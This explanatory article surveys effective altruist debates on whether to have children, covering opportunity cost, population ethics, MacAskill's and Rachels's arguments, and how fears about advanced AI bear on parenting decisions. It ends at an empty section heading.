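# Effective altruists on having children and on falling birth rates

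## What are effective altruists arguing about, and what did MacAskill's book say?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good for others, and then act on their conclusions. It took shape in the early 2010s, in Oxford and a few other cities, among people who gave large parts of their income to charities that fight malaria or parasitic worms. Many members now work on pandemics and artificial intelligence instead. Most early members were young, and as they reached the age when people start families, they began to argue about having children.

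Effective altruists argue over two questions. The first is whether someone who wants to do as much good as possible can have a child, given the money and time a child takes. The second is whether the movement should treat low birth rates as a cause area, meaning a field for funding and careers. Effective altruists judge cause areas by the scale of the problem, how neglected it is and how far extra work would help. The two questions are independent, so someone may want three children and still think that subsidising other people's births is a poor use of charitable money.

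Much of the debate took place on the EA Forum, the movement's main place for discussion, and LessWrong, an older site about reasoning and AI. Many people read both. A LessWrong dialogue, *Anna and Oliver discuss children and x-risk*, is an example of the debate over the personal question of whether to have children ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster). One speaker has the impression from many biographies that historically significant politicians and entrepreneurs nearly always had children, but concedes that this describes a pattern without explaining it.

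### The ideas in play

The personal question depends on opportunity cost, the good that the same time or money would have done in its best alternative use. In an interview Peter Singer published in *New Podcast Release*, William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the movement, told him that a donor can save a child's life for $5,000. At that price, parents who spend $15,000 on a year of nursery give up the chance to save three lives.

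In her twenties, Julia Wise, an early organiser of the movement in Boston, worried that money spent on a child would be money she could not donate. "I just thought, like, that's ethically wrong," she recalls in The Politic's *Sharing the Future*, a profile of parents in the movement. Her husband, Jeff Kaufman, resolved this by setting aside the estimated cost of a child on the condition that she could not give it away. They now have three children. Others on the forums kept arguing about whether the cost was too high.

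Few effective altruists are antinatalists, people who hold that having children is morally wrong or that society should discourage it. None of the eleven effective altruists who spoke to The Politic took that view very seriously. But in *Cultivating agency*, the writer Nadia Asparouhova describes a split in the movement. One wing is concerned with the long-run future and leans towards pronatalism, the view that more births are desirable and worth encouraging. Some people in the other, "classical" wing doubt that children are cost-effective.

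A child's own life may also count in favour of having the child. Whether it does is a question in population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that deals with acts that change who will exist and how many. The online textbook chapter *Population Ethics* lists how many children we ought to have, if any, among the practical questions that depend on population ethics.

Suppose ten people each have a wellbeing of 8, on a scale where anything above zero is a life worth living. Two of them could have a child with a wellbeing of 6, at no cost to anyone else. On the total view, an outcome is better the more wellbeing it contains in sum. The sum rises from 80 to 86, so the child makes the world better. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better only if it is better for someone. Had the couple stayed childless, nobody would exist who had missed out, and so most people take this view to imply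 that creating a happy person is not in itself an improvement. (There is also an average view, on which the birth makes things slightly worse, because the mean falls from 8 to about 7.8.)

The view that adding a happy person to the world is neutral is harder to defend than it looks. Suppose a couple can either conceive now and have a child with frequent migraines, or wait a few months and have a different child without them. If having either child is exactly as good as having none, then having one is exactly as good as having the other. Yet almost everybody thinks the couple should wait. A defender of neutrality can answer that "neutral" means "not comparable" rather than "equally good". This avoids the conclusion that the two options are equally good, but it leaves many choices unranked.

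Replacement fertility, about 2.1 births per woman, is the level at which a population holds steady without migration. At 1.4 births per woman, each generation is two-thirds the size of the last, so 900 babies are followed by 600 and then 400. In *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*, Thompson interviewed the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, who thinks the world probably fell below replacement in 2023, for the first time in history. The population can keep growing for some decades after that, because the large generations already alive are still having children.

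### Stagnation and shrinking populations

MacAskill discussed both having children and falling birth rates in *What We Owe the Future*, published in August 2022. In the book he argues for longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. He discusses falling birth rates mainly because he worries about technological stagnation.

*Book Review*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the worry that technological progress could stall, perhaps for millennia. Progress per person is slowing, and so is population growth, which leaves fewer new people to make up for the smaller advance each one brings. A stall might also prolong itself, since people who no longer expect growth protect what they have and become less willing to make the sacrifices that growth requires.

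For a longtermist, an end to progress would be a disaster rather than a disappointment because it would come at a dangerous stage of technology. Humanity can already build nuclear weapons and is learning to engineer pathogens, and has no dependable defence against either. Staying at that stage for thousands of years would be, in the reviewer's phrase, "buying a lot of lottery tickets for world destruction". At a hypothetical 1 per cent risk of final catastrophe per century, humanity would have a 90 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years but only a 37 per cent chance of lasting ten thousand. On this argument, a larger population would have more researchers, who would help humanity get through the dangerous stage sooner.

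The reviewer also identified the argument's weak point. A larger population of researchers speeds up work on both the defences and worse weapons. Faster progress helps only if the defences come first, and nobody can be sure they will.

Rupert Read disputes the premise that growth is worth having. In *Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth*, he regards "stagnation" as a loaded word for any society without economic growth, and thinks MacAskill's talk of an underpopulated world belongs to a time before people noticed ecological limits. But MacAskill does not advocate endless growth. In July 2022 he told the economist Tyler Cowen, in the Conversations with Tyler podcast episode *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism, Moral Progress, and Cultural Innovation*, that growth must level off. At 2 per cent a year for 10,000 years, he said, the economy would grow by a factor far larger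 than the number of atoms within 10,000 light years. He wants growth to continue long enough to get past a dangerous period. Read's point about limits still applies more narrowly, as a doubt about whether the planet can support more people in the meantime.

Depopulation, a long-lasting fall in world population caused by fertility below replacement, is a side topic in MacAskill's book. In a chapter addressed to longtermists, Geruso and Spears (2023) note that he mentions the risk in two places, under stagnation and under value lock-in (his term for values becoming entrenched indefinitely). They think this is too little, and complain that longtermists worry about humanity ending suddenly but neglect the possibility that it shrinks exponentially over a few centuries until only a few million people are left.

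### The passage on having children

MacAskill addresses would-be parents in the chapter on population ethics, "Is It Good to Make Happy People?" He gives three reasons to think that a child can benefit the world.

MacAskill argues that children grow up to contribute to society by paying taxes towards public goods, building infrastructure and developing new ideas about how to live and how to structure society. This is the stagnation argument applied to a single family. *Good Breeding, Population Ethics and all that* (Schliesser, 2023) quotes the passage in order to criticise it.

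Another consideration is the child's own life, which is good for the child if it goes well enough. To count this as a reason to have the child, MacAskill needs something like the total view, or at least has to reject neutrality. *Book Review* gives an argument in that direction. Most of us think it would be wrong to have a child who was certain to spend every moment in torment and wish never to have been born, so the prospect of a terrible life counts against creating it. It would be odd if the quality of the life mattered there but not for a child who was certain to have a wonderful life and burden nobody. The reviewer distrusted this whole way of arguing, and compared moral philosophers to muggers who use premises you had agreed to to take your wallet. MacAskill is willing to follow it a long way, and writes in the book that a civilisation twice as large is twice as good, provided future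 people are sufficiently well off.

MacAskill's remaining reason answers the objection, held by many people, that having children is wrong because of the carbon dioxide they will emit. He told Cowen that this view "only looks at one side of the ledger", because people also innovate, have happy lives, and may become what he called moral changemakers. Kaufman responds to the same worry in The Politic by saying that parents can pay to offset an average lifetime's emissions. *Against anti-natalism*, an EA Forum post, also takes the total view and concludes that would-be parents should think chiefly about their own happiness, because the decision will affect that far more than anything else. The post adds that people who do not want children do not need climate change as an excuse.

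The argument for counting a child's benefits to the world as well as the harms is logically sound but modest. A child's carbon emissions don't show that the world would be better without the child, because they have to be weighed against the benefits. But listing benefits doesn't show that they outweigh the harms, and MacAskill gave no figures for either in the interview. A reader with a person-affecting view would also exclude the child's own happiness, one of the larger benefits, and would weigh the emissions only against the child's contributions in ideas and taxes.

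MacAskill hedges the passage by writing that governments should not restrict reproductive rights, for instance by limiting access to contraception or banning abortion. He also concludes only mildly that we could once again "see having kids as a way of positively contributing to the world". He lists raising a family as one of several ways to live a good life, alongside helping the people around you, giving to charity and working in a socially valuable job, but never calls it the best thing a person can do. He told Cowen that the number of people alive today matters far less than whether humanity has a long future.

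### Should MacAskill have children himself?

Cowen called MacAskill one of the five most influential philosophers in the world, then asked him whether that meant he should give up having children.

MacAskill first said that people in general should make their own reproductive choices, then explained his own. He thought many people have children to add meaning to their lives, but his projects already gave him a great deal of meaning, and he did not share that motive. He then considered his effect on the world. A child would take time from other work, but he thought having a family was good and might send a good signal. He had never felt particularly drawn to having a family, so it was "currently not my plan", and he counted the extra good he could do without children as a further benefit.

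MacAskill's choice not to have children, which Asparouhova mentions in brackets right after his views, is consistent with his praise of parenthood. In the book he claims that raising a child well does good, but not that everyone has a duty to do it or that it does more good than any other use of twenty years. Somebody with an unusual chance to do good elsewhere would give up more of that good by raising a child. They can agree with the passage and still spend the time on something else, just as a blood donor can admire kidney donation without donating a kidney.

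His case is less useful as a guide than it may seem, though, because his wishes didn't conflict with his impact. Wise badly wanted a child but believed that the money belonged to other people. MacAskill doesn't say in his answer how much weight someone in her position should give to wanting a child.

### Has he changed his mind since?

MacAskill does not appear to have withdrawn the passage or the answer, but he has mostly moved on to other subjects. *William MacAskill*, his page on the website of Forethought, the research organisation where he now works, lists twenty pieces from August 2025 to April 2026. Most concern AI and the long-run future, and no title mentions birth rates or children. However, two of his background beliefs that bear on what he wrote in 2022 have shifted.

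"I've really changed my view on AI timelines," MacAskill told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation he co-founded, referring to estimates of when AI will match or exceed people at most important tasks. He has since told Singer that AI will more likely than not automate research and development, with AI scientists eventually replacing human ones entirely. If he is right, a shortage of human researchers is a much weaker reason to fear stagnation, and the argument from children's future contributions loses some of its force. The argument from the child's own happiness does not depend on who does the research.

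MacAskill's population ethics has also shifted. The best-known difficulty for the total view is the Repugnant Conclusion: for any population of blissful people, however large, some far larger population with lives barely worth living would be better, because the small amounts of wellbeing add up to more. In 2022 MacAskill told Cowen that accepting this was the least bad of the unwelcome options in population ethics. By April 2026 he no longer wanted to accept it. *The Saturation View* (MacAskill 2026) presents a new theory he developed with Christian Tarsney, and the newsletter version lists the Repugnant Conclusion among the major problems with the total view.

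Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* explains the new theory, the saturation view, with a map. Every possible kind of experience has a place on the map, and each life lights up the region where its experiences belong. The first lives in a region brighten it a lot, and similar lives then add less and less light, up to a limit. On the total view, a happy child adds the same amount of value however many similar people already exist. On the saturation view, the child adds less as the number of similar lives grows, but an extra happy life doesn't become bad merely because there are many like it. The new theory therefore weakens the claim that "twice as large is twice as good" and leaves room for the milder claim that a good life is worth adding. MacAskill has revised his theory of value, but this doesn't amount to revising his view of parenthood.

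### Schliesser's objection

The philosopher Eric Schliesser thinks MacAskill should have been warier of the whole subject. He reviewed the book in a series of posts on the academic blog Crooked Timber, and the fourth, in January 2023, was about the population chapter.

Schliesser first disputes MacAskill's history, in which population ethics was neglected until Derek Parfit published *Reasons and Persons* in 1984. He says governments and their advisers had been weighing the size and quality of populations for centuries. His examples include William Petty, who worked out the arithmetic of managing populations in the seventeenth century while terrorising the Irish, and Francis Galton, Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher, whose advances in statistics developed alongside eugenics. Most of these thinkers worried about the children of the poor, the Irish or the Jews. Schliesser writes that population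 ethics itself "generates an unhealthy interest in other people's reproductive choices". He also thinks it invites calculations that have no sound basis, and cites Keynes, who argued in 1937 that there is no basis for calculating the probability of some future events.

His sharpest point concerns policy. He grants that MacAskill writes mainly about how many people there are and explicitly rejects bans on abortion and limits on contraception. But MacAskill also urges his readers to vote and take up political activism, and justifies having children partly by what they will contribute in taxes, infrastructure and ideas. Schliesser observes that voters in some countries do not regard every group's children as future taxpayers. A government could accept all of MacAskill's stated limits and still favour the parents it expected to produce the most useful children. Schliesser adds that clinics and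 regulators already consider parental "risk factors" for a child's welfare when deciding who may have IVF.

There is a fairly good reply to the charge of unhealthy interest, and a commenter called "engels" gave most of it under the post. Environmental ethics also examines what other people consume, and few would dismiss the field for that reason. Private acts affect others, and somebody has to think about how. This can become nosy, but it does not have to. The moderators of *Debate*, an EA Forum discussion of depopulation, drew a similar line when they reminded participants that a person can worry about low fertility without changing their view of abortion or contraception.

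MacAskill had discussed coercion in his interview with Cowen, six months before Schliesser wrote. MacAskill agreed that subsidies for births seemed acceptable. Cowen argued that a tax on not having children would then amount to the same policy, and that restricting abortion might do some good even if many other methods were better. MacAskill replied that he thinks giving to charity is good, but it hardly follows that the state should lock up people who refuse. He said we have to give weight to several moral views, including those that hold coercion is wrong whatever it achieves, and that force could easily backfire.

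That deals with bans, but it is a weaker answer to Schliesser's case, in which the state forces nobody but pays some parents more than others. Both of MacAskill's positive reasons allow a planner to rank children by how much they are likely to contribute or how happy they are likely to be. He could reply that the rankings would be unreliable, that governments which tried them have an appalling record, and that equal treatment is one of the moral views he gives weight to. These replies would be consistent with what he has said, but on Schliesser's reading he left them out of the book. A promise to protect contraception and abortion is no substitute for them, since a government can pay only one group to have children without restricting either.

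## Does raising a child cost more good than it does?

Before MacAskill praised having children, Stuart Rachels, a philosopher at the University of Alabama, argued in *The Immorality of Having Children* (2013) that it is wrong. He began with the US government's estimate that a middle-income family would spend about $227,000 on a child born in 2010, and argued that the money would do far more good if the parents gave it to the poor. He named this the Famine Relief Argument, after Peter Singer's argument that we ought to prevent something very bad whenever we can do so without giving up anything of comparable importance. Rachels's objection is the opportunity cost, so it doesn't depend on children making the world worse. He doesn't want anyone to scold parents, which he expects would irritate them and achieve little else.

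The government's figure covers only the years before the child turns 18 and excludes the parents' time. In *The Cost of Kids* (first written in 2012), Brian Tomasik tried to include college and that time. He used present values, the sums a parent would have to invest today at 5 per cent to meet the later bills. He estimated about $150,000 for living costs, $60,000 for college and $100,000 for five hours of chores a week at $30 an hour, and put the total at $300,000 or more.

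The time estimate is the least reliable part. Tomasik originally put it at about $380,000, and cut it after criticism from Bernadette Young, an Oxford doctor who was then expecting a child. He also concedes that parents who take the hours from their existing leisure may lose nothing significant.

### How many lives is that?

In 2020 a writer on the EA Forum converted a later government estimate of the cost of raising a child, $233,610, into lives. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that donating $1,690 to the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bed nets, would do as much good as saving a life. Dividing the first figure by the second gave about 138 lives per child.

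The same calculation gives a much lower answer today. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, updated in September 2025, puts the cost of saving a life with bed nets at $5,500, which lowers the answer from 138 to about 42. With vitamin A supplements, the cheapest of GiveWell's four top programmes at $3,500 per life, the answer is about 67. Raising a child has also become more expensive. Berger (2022), in *The price of parenthood in the age of inflation*, reported a cost of at least $300,000, which would raise the two answers to about 55 and 86.

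The fall from 138 to 42 probably overstates how much the price of saving a life has risen. A commenter on *How Much Money Saves A Life?*, a post on the blog Thing of Things, argued that GiveWell's recent figures refer to actual lives saved, while the 2020 figure referred to outcomes as good as saving a life, which could be several smaller benefits added together.

Rachels cited a price of $205 per life saved in a footnote. At that price, the money spent raising a child could have saved about 1,100 lives. Kaufman (2013), in *OK to Have Kids?*, traced the $205 figure to an old estimate for routine vaccination and instead used GiveWell's figure at the time, $2,300.

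At any of these prices, the money would do far more good if donated than if spent raising a child. Rachels saw no need to settle whether adding a happy person improves the world, because saving many lives is better than creating one. Even on the total view, the child's own happiness counts for roughly one life, so $5,500 in lost donations would cancel it. The child may also contribute taxes and ideas, as MacAskill says, but so may the children saved by bed nets.

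### Would the parents have donated the money?

All of these calculations depend on the assumption that the parents would have given the money away if they hadn't had the child.

Suppose two couples each have $120,000 a year after tax, and raising a child costs $13,000 a year. The first couple gives a fixed 10 per cent, or $12,000. When they have a child, they take cheaper holidays and put off buying a bigger flat but still give $12,000, so their donations save as many lives as before. The second couple lives on $50,000 and gives away the other $70,000. They have no holidays to cut, so their donations fall to $57,000 when they have a child. Over 18 years they give about $234,000 less, and the figure of 42 lives comes from that reduction.

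Most people would otherwise have donated some of the money they spend on a child, but not all of it. The number of lives forgone is *s* × *C* ÷ *p*, where *s* is the share of the child's cost that the parents would otherwise have donated, *C* is that cost and *p* is the price of saving a life. Marshall Bierson, who found Rachels's argument powerful, wrote in a 2021 article for the Prindle Institute, an ethics centre, of money that he "could, and probably partly would" have spent on malaria nets and vitamin A. If "partly" means half, he will save about 21 fewer lives by raising his child.

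The first couple's donations can still fall if their careers suffer. If one of them forgoes $50,000 in earnings, their 10 per cent shrinks by $5,000, or nearly one life. That loss is real, but much smaller than 138 lives.

Rachels knew that his argument depended on the donation, and he tells readers both to stay childless and to give away what they save. He compares having children to smoking, which limits how healthy a person can be, though not smoking doesn't guarantee good health. He would say that the first couple ought to give more. Perhaps they should, but then the dispute is over how much anyone should give, and the child is just the largest expense.

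### Separate budgets

Many effective altruists answer Rachels by dividing their resources into a personal budget, for their own lives, and an altruistic budget, for doing the most good. Raising a child would be a terrible use of the altruistic budget, but many people would rather use their personal budget for a child than for travel, a nicer home or an easier job.

Kaufman's fund for Wise put this into practice. When he proposed it, all her take-home pay went to charity, while his salary covered donations, household expenses and savings. The fund came out of his earnings, and she could have spent it on good holidays. She told The Politic that once she couldn't donate the money, what she most wanted to do with it was have a child. The couple have given away about half of their pre-tax income since 2012, including $400,000 in one recent year.

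Young and her husband Toby Ord, a philosopher in the movement, agreed that they could pay for a child with money they had not pledged to donate. They each planned to contribute to a "baby budget". Young expected to give away half her income over her lifetime. She thought that staying childless to raise this to 55 per cent would be a greater sacrifice than all the rest of her giving, and she didn't believe she could sustain it.

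Rachels argues that his view isn't too demanding, because staying childless takes no effort and happiness research suggests that childless couples are at least as happy as parents. He admits that the two groups differ in other ways, such as income and education. The averages are also a poor guide for someone like Wise, who felt increasingly hollow at the thought of growing old without children. Rachels doesn't call having children immoral for people whose desire is so strong that they cannot choose otherwise. This exception could cover a fair number of the people who agonise over his argument.

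The critics and the parents end up with fairly similar views. Kaufman compares having a child to taking a $56,000 job you enjoy over a $72,000 job you like less. Tomasik compares it to earning $120,000 instead of $140,000, and warns altruists against looking down on parents.

I find the separate budgets argument convincing as a point about consistency, because someone who spends money on travel or a pleasant flat can't object only to children as a luxury.

 

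The reply doesn't settle how large a personal budget should be, however, and it fails if the budget quietly grows when the baby arrives.

### Time and careers

For people who do most of their good through their jobs, the main worry is lost work. In 80,000 Hours' *My thoughts on parenting and having an impactful career* (2023), Michelle Hutchinson, who directed the organisation's one-on-one advising, guesses that her lifetime impact will be somewhat lower than if she had never had her son, but in a "similar ballpark". She works about five and a half days a week and would otherwise probably work six, a loss of about 8 per cent. She used to travel every six weeks or so and now goes once or twice a year. She also has less time for dinners with people in her field and for reading out of curiosity. Nursery costs about £350 a week.

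Hutchinson can't think of a job that motherhood has closed to her, and she noticed no lasting change in her motivation. But she warns that she may be biased towards thinking she can have it all. Her husband has a flexible job, and she has family nearby.

*Kids or No Kids* (2023), an anonymous EA Forum post, is by a mother who had been much less sure that she wanted a child. She and her partner, who both worked 50 to 60 hours a week, spent hundreds of hours over two years on the decision, and planned a typical day in half-hour blocks. They decided to have a child and hire a full-time nanny, at about £40,000 a year. She expected the effect on her impact to be smaller than the uncertainty in her career estimates. Much of the nanny's pay buys back working hours, so adding the full cost of childcare to the full value of the parents' lost time would be double counting.

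She worried about heavy-tailed careers, in which a few people achieve most of the results and working slightly fewer hours may greatly reduce what someone achieves. For example, a founder with a baby might lose the company. An academic on the forum replied to this kind of worry that young people tend to compare their best imaginable childless career with a realistic career as a parent, and that most of them would not have founded such a company anyway.

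He also thought children could be motivating. He had dawdled over a book for about four years, but finished it in about 18 months once his daughter was born and he needed a house. He admits that earning more isn't the same as doing more good. Another mother got nothing done for three months after the birth, little for the next three, and about half her usual work until her child was one. In total she lost eight or nine months of work, between 2 and 3 per cent of a 30-year career.

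These accounts come from people who are glad they had children. The essays by Hutchinson and the anonymous mother head the list on the EA Forum's *Parenting* page. Parents whose careers fell apart may have neither the time nor the wish to write such an essay. The children were also very young. Hutchinson's son was three, and the anonymous mother's baby was four months old.

### Will the children of altruists do unusual good?

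Some effective altruists hope that a child will grow up to be an altruist too, and so make up for the good the parents gave up to raise them. They often cite the economist Bryan Caplan, whose *Selfish Reasons to Have More Kids* reviews decades of twin and adoption studies. Caplan concludes that, within the normal range of homes, genes shape how children turn out far more than upbringing does. If generosity is partly heritable, the children of generous people should be more generous than average.

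But if genes matter most, Tomasik points out, an altruist could donate sperm or eggs instead of spending 18 years raising a child. If upbringing matters more, there are billions of other young people to talk to, and some will be more receptive than one's own child. Defenders of the upbringing argument reply that parents strongly influence their children's religion and politics, which effective altruism resembles in some ways. A parent on the forum, paraphrasing Caplan, answered that parents mostly influence which labels their children adopt, so a child may call herself a Christian but seldom go to church.

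A related argument concerns the movement as a whole. Suppose the world contains only altruists and egoists, and each group is equally good at converting the other's children. If the altruists have fewer children, the egoists will come to outnumber them. One forum user cited the Shakers, a celibate Christian sect that had dwindled to two elderly members. Another replied that the Shakers had lasted since 1770, longer than most 1960s communes, even though the communes had plenty of babies.

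The model correctly implies that a group with few children needs more converts, but recruiting them currently takes far less money and time than raising children. Even if every child became a dedicated altruist, the parents would have spent $233,610 on each recruit. A volunteer who ran a university group for five to ten hours a week thought that starting one could bring in at least one fairly dedicated member a year. Tomasik's five hours of weekly chores add up to nearly 5,000 hours over 19 years, enough to run such a group for a decade or two. Some of the recruits will drift away, as will some of the children. The argument for having children will get stronger if converts become scarce.

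Parents in the movement also dislike what this hope could do to a family. One who had spent years on community-building called it a recipe for strained relationships. Rachels expects children under such pressure to become neurotic or to rebel. He adds that a child who absorbed the lesson might decide that the best way to improve the world is to have children and raise them well, and the grandchildren might decide the same. The couple in *Kids or No Kids* counted a small expected benefit from their child's future work, but agreed they would be happy with a child who just wanted a nice life.

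### Having children because you want them

In *Having children is not the most effective way to improve the world*, Kat Woods tells people to drop the altruistic reasons for having children. If you want more people to exist, she says, $10,000 spent on bed nets is roughly equivalent to two extra children. If you want to spread good ideas, mentoring young adults reaches more people. She compares the wish for children to the wish for romantic relationships, a deep need that some people have and others lack, and that argument probably can't change. She thinks people should have children if they really want them and shouldn't if they really don't.

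Kaufman asked who in the movement was arguing otherwise. He said the usual positions were Rachels's and his own. Woods replied that she had known a few people who called children the most effective way to improve the world, though she suspected that most had wanted children first and found the reasons later. She added that they never seemed to compare the cost with that of mentoring. Another commenter pointed out that Woods's bed-net figure holds only if parents don't respond to lower child mortality by having fewer babies.

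Woods also rejects the idea that people owe their parents grandchildren, because nobody can bind a minor to a lifelong contract. A critic replied that people have many duties they never consented to, such as paying taxes, serving on juries and rescuing drowning children. Others answered that people can escape many of those duties by moving abroad, or that a utilitarian has no special duties to parents. This is a fair argument, but few effective altruists seem to be having children out of duty to their parents.

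The strongest objection was to her claim that it is a bad idea to make ethical arguments for or against having children. One commenter called having children one of the biggest ethical decisions in a person's life, and saw no reason to exempt it from debate when people readily debate jobs and donations. Woods herself says in the same post that the opportunity costs of having children are a more compelling argument than any in favor of having them. Her advice is sensible for people with strong feelings, but less useful to people like the couple in *Kids or No Kids*, who found the decision very close and had to weigh reasons for and against.

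### A child's carbon footprint

Seth Wynes and Kimberly Nicholas estimated in 2017 that having one fewer child saves 23.7 to 117.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, compared with 0.3 to 1.6 tonnes for a plant-based diet. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, later took account of climate policy, which should make future people's emissions much lower, and put the saving from one fewer child at about 4 tonnes. A commenter on *Against anti-natalism* noted that this makes having a child comparable to other lifestyle choices, such as owning a car.

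Another commenter there used a price of $50 per tonne removed. At that price, removing 4 tonnes costs $200 a year, and removing even 117.7 tonnes costs less than $6,000, under half of the roughly $13,000 that parents spend directly. People who worry about animals may find the child's diet a bigger problem. A third commenter estimated that farmers in rich countries raise at least 20 land animals a year for each person.

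### Do effective altruists have few children?

Many people in the movement assume so, but the evidence is thin. In a forum discussion, Kaufman informally counted parents in the movement. Five of the ten best-known effective altruists he could think of were parents. He knew of eight among the 32 people in Wikipedia's category for the movement, and nine among the forum's 50 highest-scoring posters. The last two counts are minimums, because he didn't know whether many of the others had children. The person he was debating compared the counts with a worldwide parenthood rate of 70 to 80 per cent among mature adults.

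That comparison is unfair because the movement is young. Well-educated Westerners often have their first child in their mid-to-late thirties, and many effective altruists haven't reached that age. Parents also go to fewer meetups and post less online, so counting people in either place will undercount them. A count at a single event can also make parenthood look more common than it is. Wise told The Politic about a GiveWell meeting where about half the attendees were expecting babies.

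The closest thing to survey data in the discussion came from readers of Slate Star Codex, a blog popular with effective altruists and the predecessor of Astral Codex Ten. About 24 per cent had at least one child, at an average age of 33. More than half of those over 40 did, while another participant cited a figure of 85 per cent for American women over 40. This large gap is hard to interpret because many of the blog's readers aren't effective altruists and the American figure covers only women.

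A proper test would compare effective altruists with people of the same age, sex, education, income and religiosity, preferably in the same cities, since housing is more expensive in places like San Francisco. Even if effective altruists still had fewer children, that wouldn't show that arguments like Rachels's had dissuaded anyone from having them. Some of the childless people in the discussion said they had simply never wanted children.

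## Does the prospect of advanced AI change the decision to have a child?

Some people on LessWrong think AI may kill everyone within a few decades, which gives them a reason to hesitate about having children. One user had always expected to become a parent, but began to find the idea distressing as forecasts for the arrival of powerful AI moved earlier. The user asked whether the children would suffer, whether that would be the parents' fault, and whether a happy childhood could mean anything without a future. Several people answered the last question by saying that, as children, they had lived in the moment and hardly thought about the future.

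In that discussion and a later one, *Would you have a baby in 2024?*, people switched between what is fair to the child, how much the parents' work would suffer, and what the child might contribute as an adult. AI affects these considerations to very different degrees.

### Is it fair to the child?

Parents worried about bringing children into a dangerous world long before AI. In *Raising children on the eve of AI*, Wise (2024) recalls that a friend's parents asked their priest in the 1980s whether it was all right to have a child under the threat of nuclear war. The priest said yes, which looks like good advice partly because the war never came. Wise thinks a reasonably happy life that ends early is better for the person than no life. Most children seem to her to enjoy life from about the age of one, so she thinks even 5, 10 or 20 more years would be well worth it for hers. Her older children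 told her they were glad to be alive even if humanity didn't last much longer. They are not a neutral sample, since they are happy and were answering their own parent, but it is hard to think of better people to ask.

A rough calculation supports her. If a child has a 20 per cent chance of dying at 10 and an 80 per cent chance of living to 80, the expected length of life is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 80, or 66 years. The risk shortens the child's expected life by 14 years, which is a serious loss but not nearly enough to make never existing the better option. Even with a 90 per cent chance of dying at 10, the expected length of life would be 17 years.

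The total can't fall below 10 years, so if childhood is good, no risk of early death can make the total negative. An opponent has to say that a life needs some minimum length to be worth starting. If that minimum is an expected 40 years, the objection holds only if the chance of death at 10 exceeds 57 per cent. Some people put the risk that high. In *Mourning a life without AI*, Nikola Jurkovic (2025) thought it more likely than not that AI would kill everyone within 20 years, and put the overall chance of doom at about two-thirds.

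One reply to Jurkovic pointed out that around half of all children in history died before they were 15, so under a minimum like that, a 50 per cent risk would have ruled out parenthood until industrial times. An antinatalist answered that those parents expected their children to grow up, whereas someone with Jurkovic's beliefs expects the child to die before learning to drive or having a first kiss. Another commenter replied that a child who dies when everyone else does gets no less time than others born the same day. This answers the complaint that the child gets less time than its peers, but the child still loses years of life.

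The case against having children is stronger if AI could bring something worse than death. Wise says she is assuming that it couldn't, and that anyone on the fence should think harder than she has about dystopia and torture. A commenter under Jurkovic's post warned that "if we build God, we build the real possibility of Hell". Suppose some of the children who would have lived to 80 instead have ten good years followed by seventy that are each as bad as a good year is good. The chance of that would have to reach about 47 per cent for the expected good and bad years to cancel out. If the suffering lasted longer than seventy years, a smaller chance would be enough.

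The expected value of a child's life is hard to calculate if the child might live for a very long time. Jurkovic thinks AI might let people live in a utopia for billions of years, so he puts his own expected lifespan in the billions of years. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a billion happy years is worth a million happy years in expectation, which would be enough to justify having the child, but an equal chance of a billion terrible years cancels it out. Nobody can estimate either chance well enough to rely on the difference.

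Jurkovic himself finds it hard to think in expected years. He imagines a button with a 60 per cent chance of killing him and a 15 per cent chance of sending him to utopia for billions of years. He would be very scared to press it, although the average outcome is excellent. People who have a child take a similar gamble on the child's behalf. The comparison isn't exact, because a child who doesn't exist yet has no life to lose.

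Readers with a person-affecting view have a more basic objection to the calculation, because they don't count the 66 good years as a reason to have the child. If they still think creating a miserable life is bad, even a small chance of one is a reason not to have the child. But this reasoning applies to nearly every birth, with or without AI.

### The parents' work

Children take the most time when they are babies. One mother on the EA Forum lost eight or nine months of work, which is a small part of a long career but about a quarter of the time she has if only the next three years matter.

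Daniel Kokotajlo, who now forecasts AI progress at the AI Futures Project, gave his reasons on LessWrong for not having a second child. His estimate of the chance of advanced AI by 2040 had risen from 30 per cent to more than 70 per cent, and he had since come to expect it even sooner. He thought the decision depended largely on whether a person is working to reduce the risk from AI and whether a child would substantially interfere with that work, as he thought it would in his own case.

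Another commenter had worked for about four years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose staff are among the most pessimistic about AI, and was having a baby that year anyway. But the commenter agreed that anyone who thinks disaster may well be two years away has a solid reason not to spend those years pregnant or with an infant.

Kokotajlo's reason applies to few people: those who expect advanced AI soon, have a job that could affect the outcome, and would lose hours from that job rather than from their leisure if they had a child. Wise accepts that some of these people will put the work first and that others will make personal decisions however they want. She doubts that parenthood makes people, especially mothers, more productive. She also thinks it would be corrosive for a field to treat forgoing children as a sign of dedication.

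One commenter gave the opposite advice, that people who are going to have children should probably have them soon. The hardest part of parenting comes first and the rewards grow, so people who start earlier have longer to enjoy them. Rapid changes in AI may also require a lot of attention later, and parents of older children have more to spare. This is good advice only if the busy period is still some years off. A couple who conceive in December 2026 will have a newborn in autumn 2027, when a child born in 2024 will be about three.

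Others advise ignoring timelines. A commenter in *Would you have a baby in 2024?* told people to have a child if they would have wanted one without the recent progress in AI. The commenter argued that the child gets a wonderful future if researchers solve alignment (making AI do what people want), and that having had a child makes no difference if they fail and AI quickly kills everyone. The commenter called this "basically a freeroll", a bet that you can win but can't lose.

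However, someone replied that parents who expect their child to die will live with far more anguish, and that the death might matter to the child. The commenter had also conceded that there are intermediate outcomes in which a child could have a bad time. The anguish has since spread beyond LessWrong. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) describes Molly Kinder, who studies AI's effects on jobs, reading warnings of human extinction a block from where she had just hugged her four-year-old goodbye. Kinder told CNN that she "immediately reacted to it as a mother".

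Parents may also find having a child worthwhile sooner than they expect. One woman in the 2024 discussion had assumed a child wouldn't be worth having if the world ended within a few years of the birth. A month after her first baby was born, she suddenly felt it would have been worth it even if the world ended the next day. She warned that other people might feel differently. She was expecting her second child when she wrote this.

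### The child's future work

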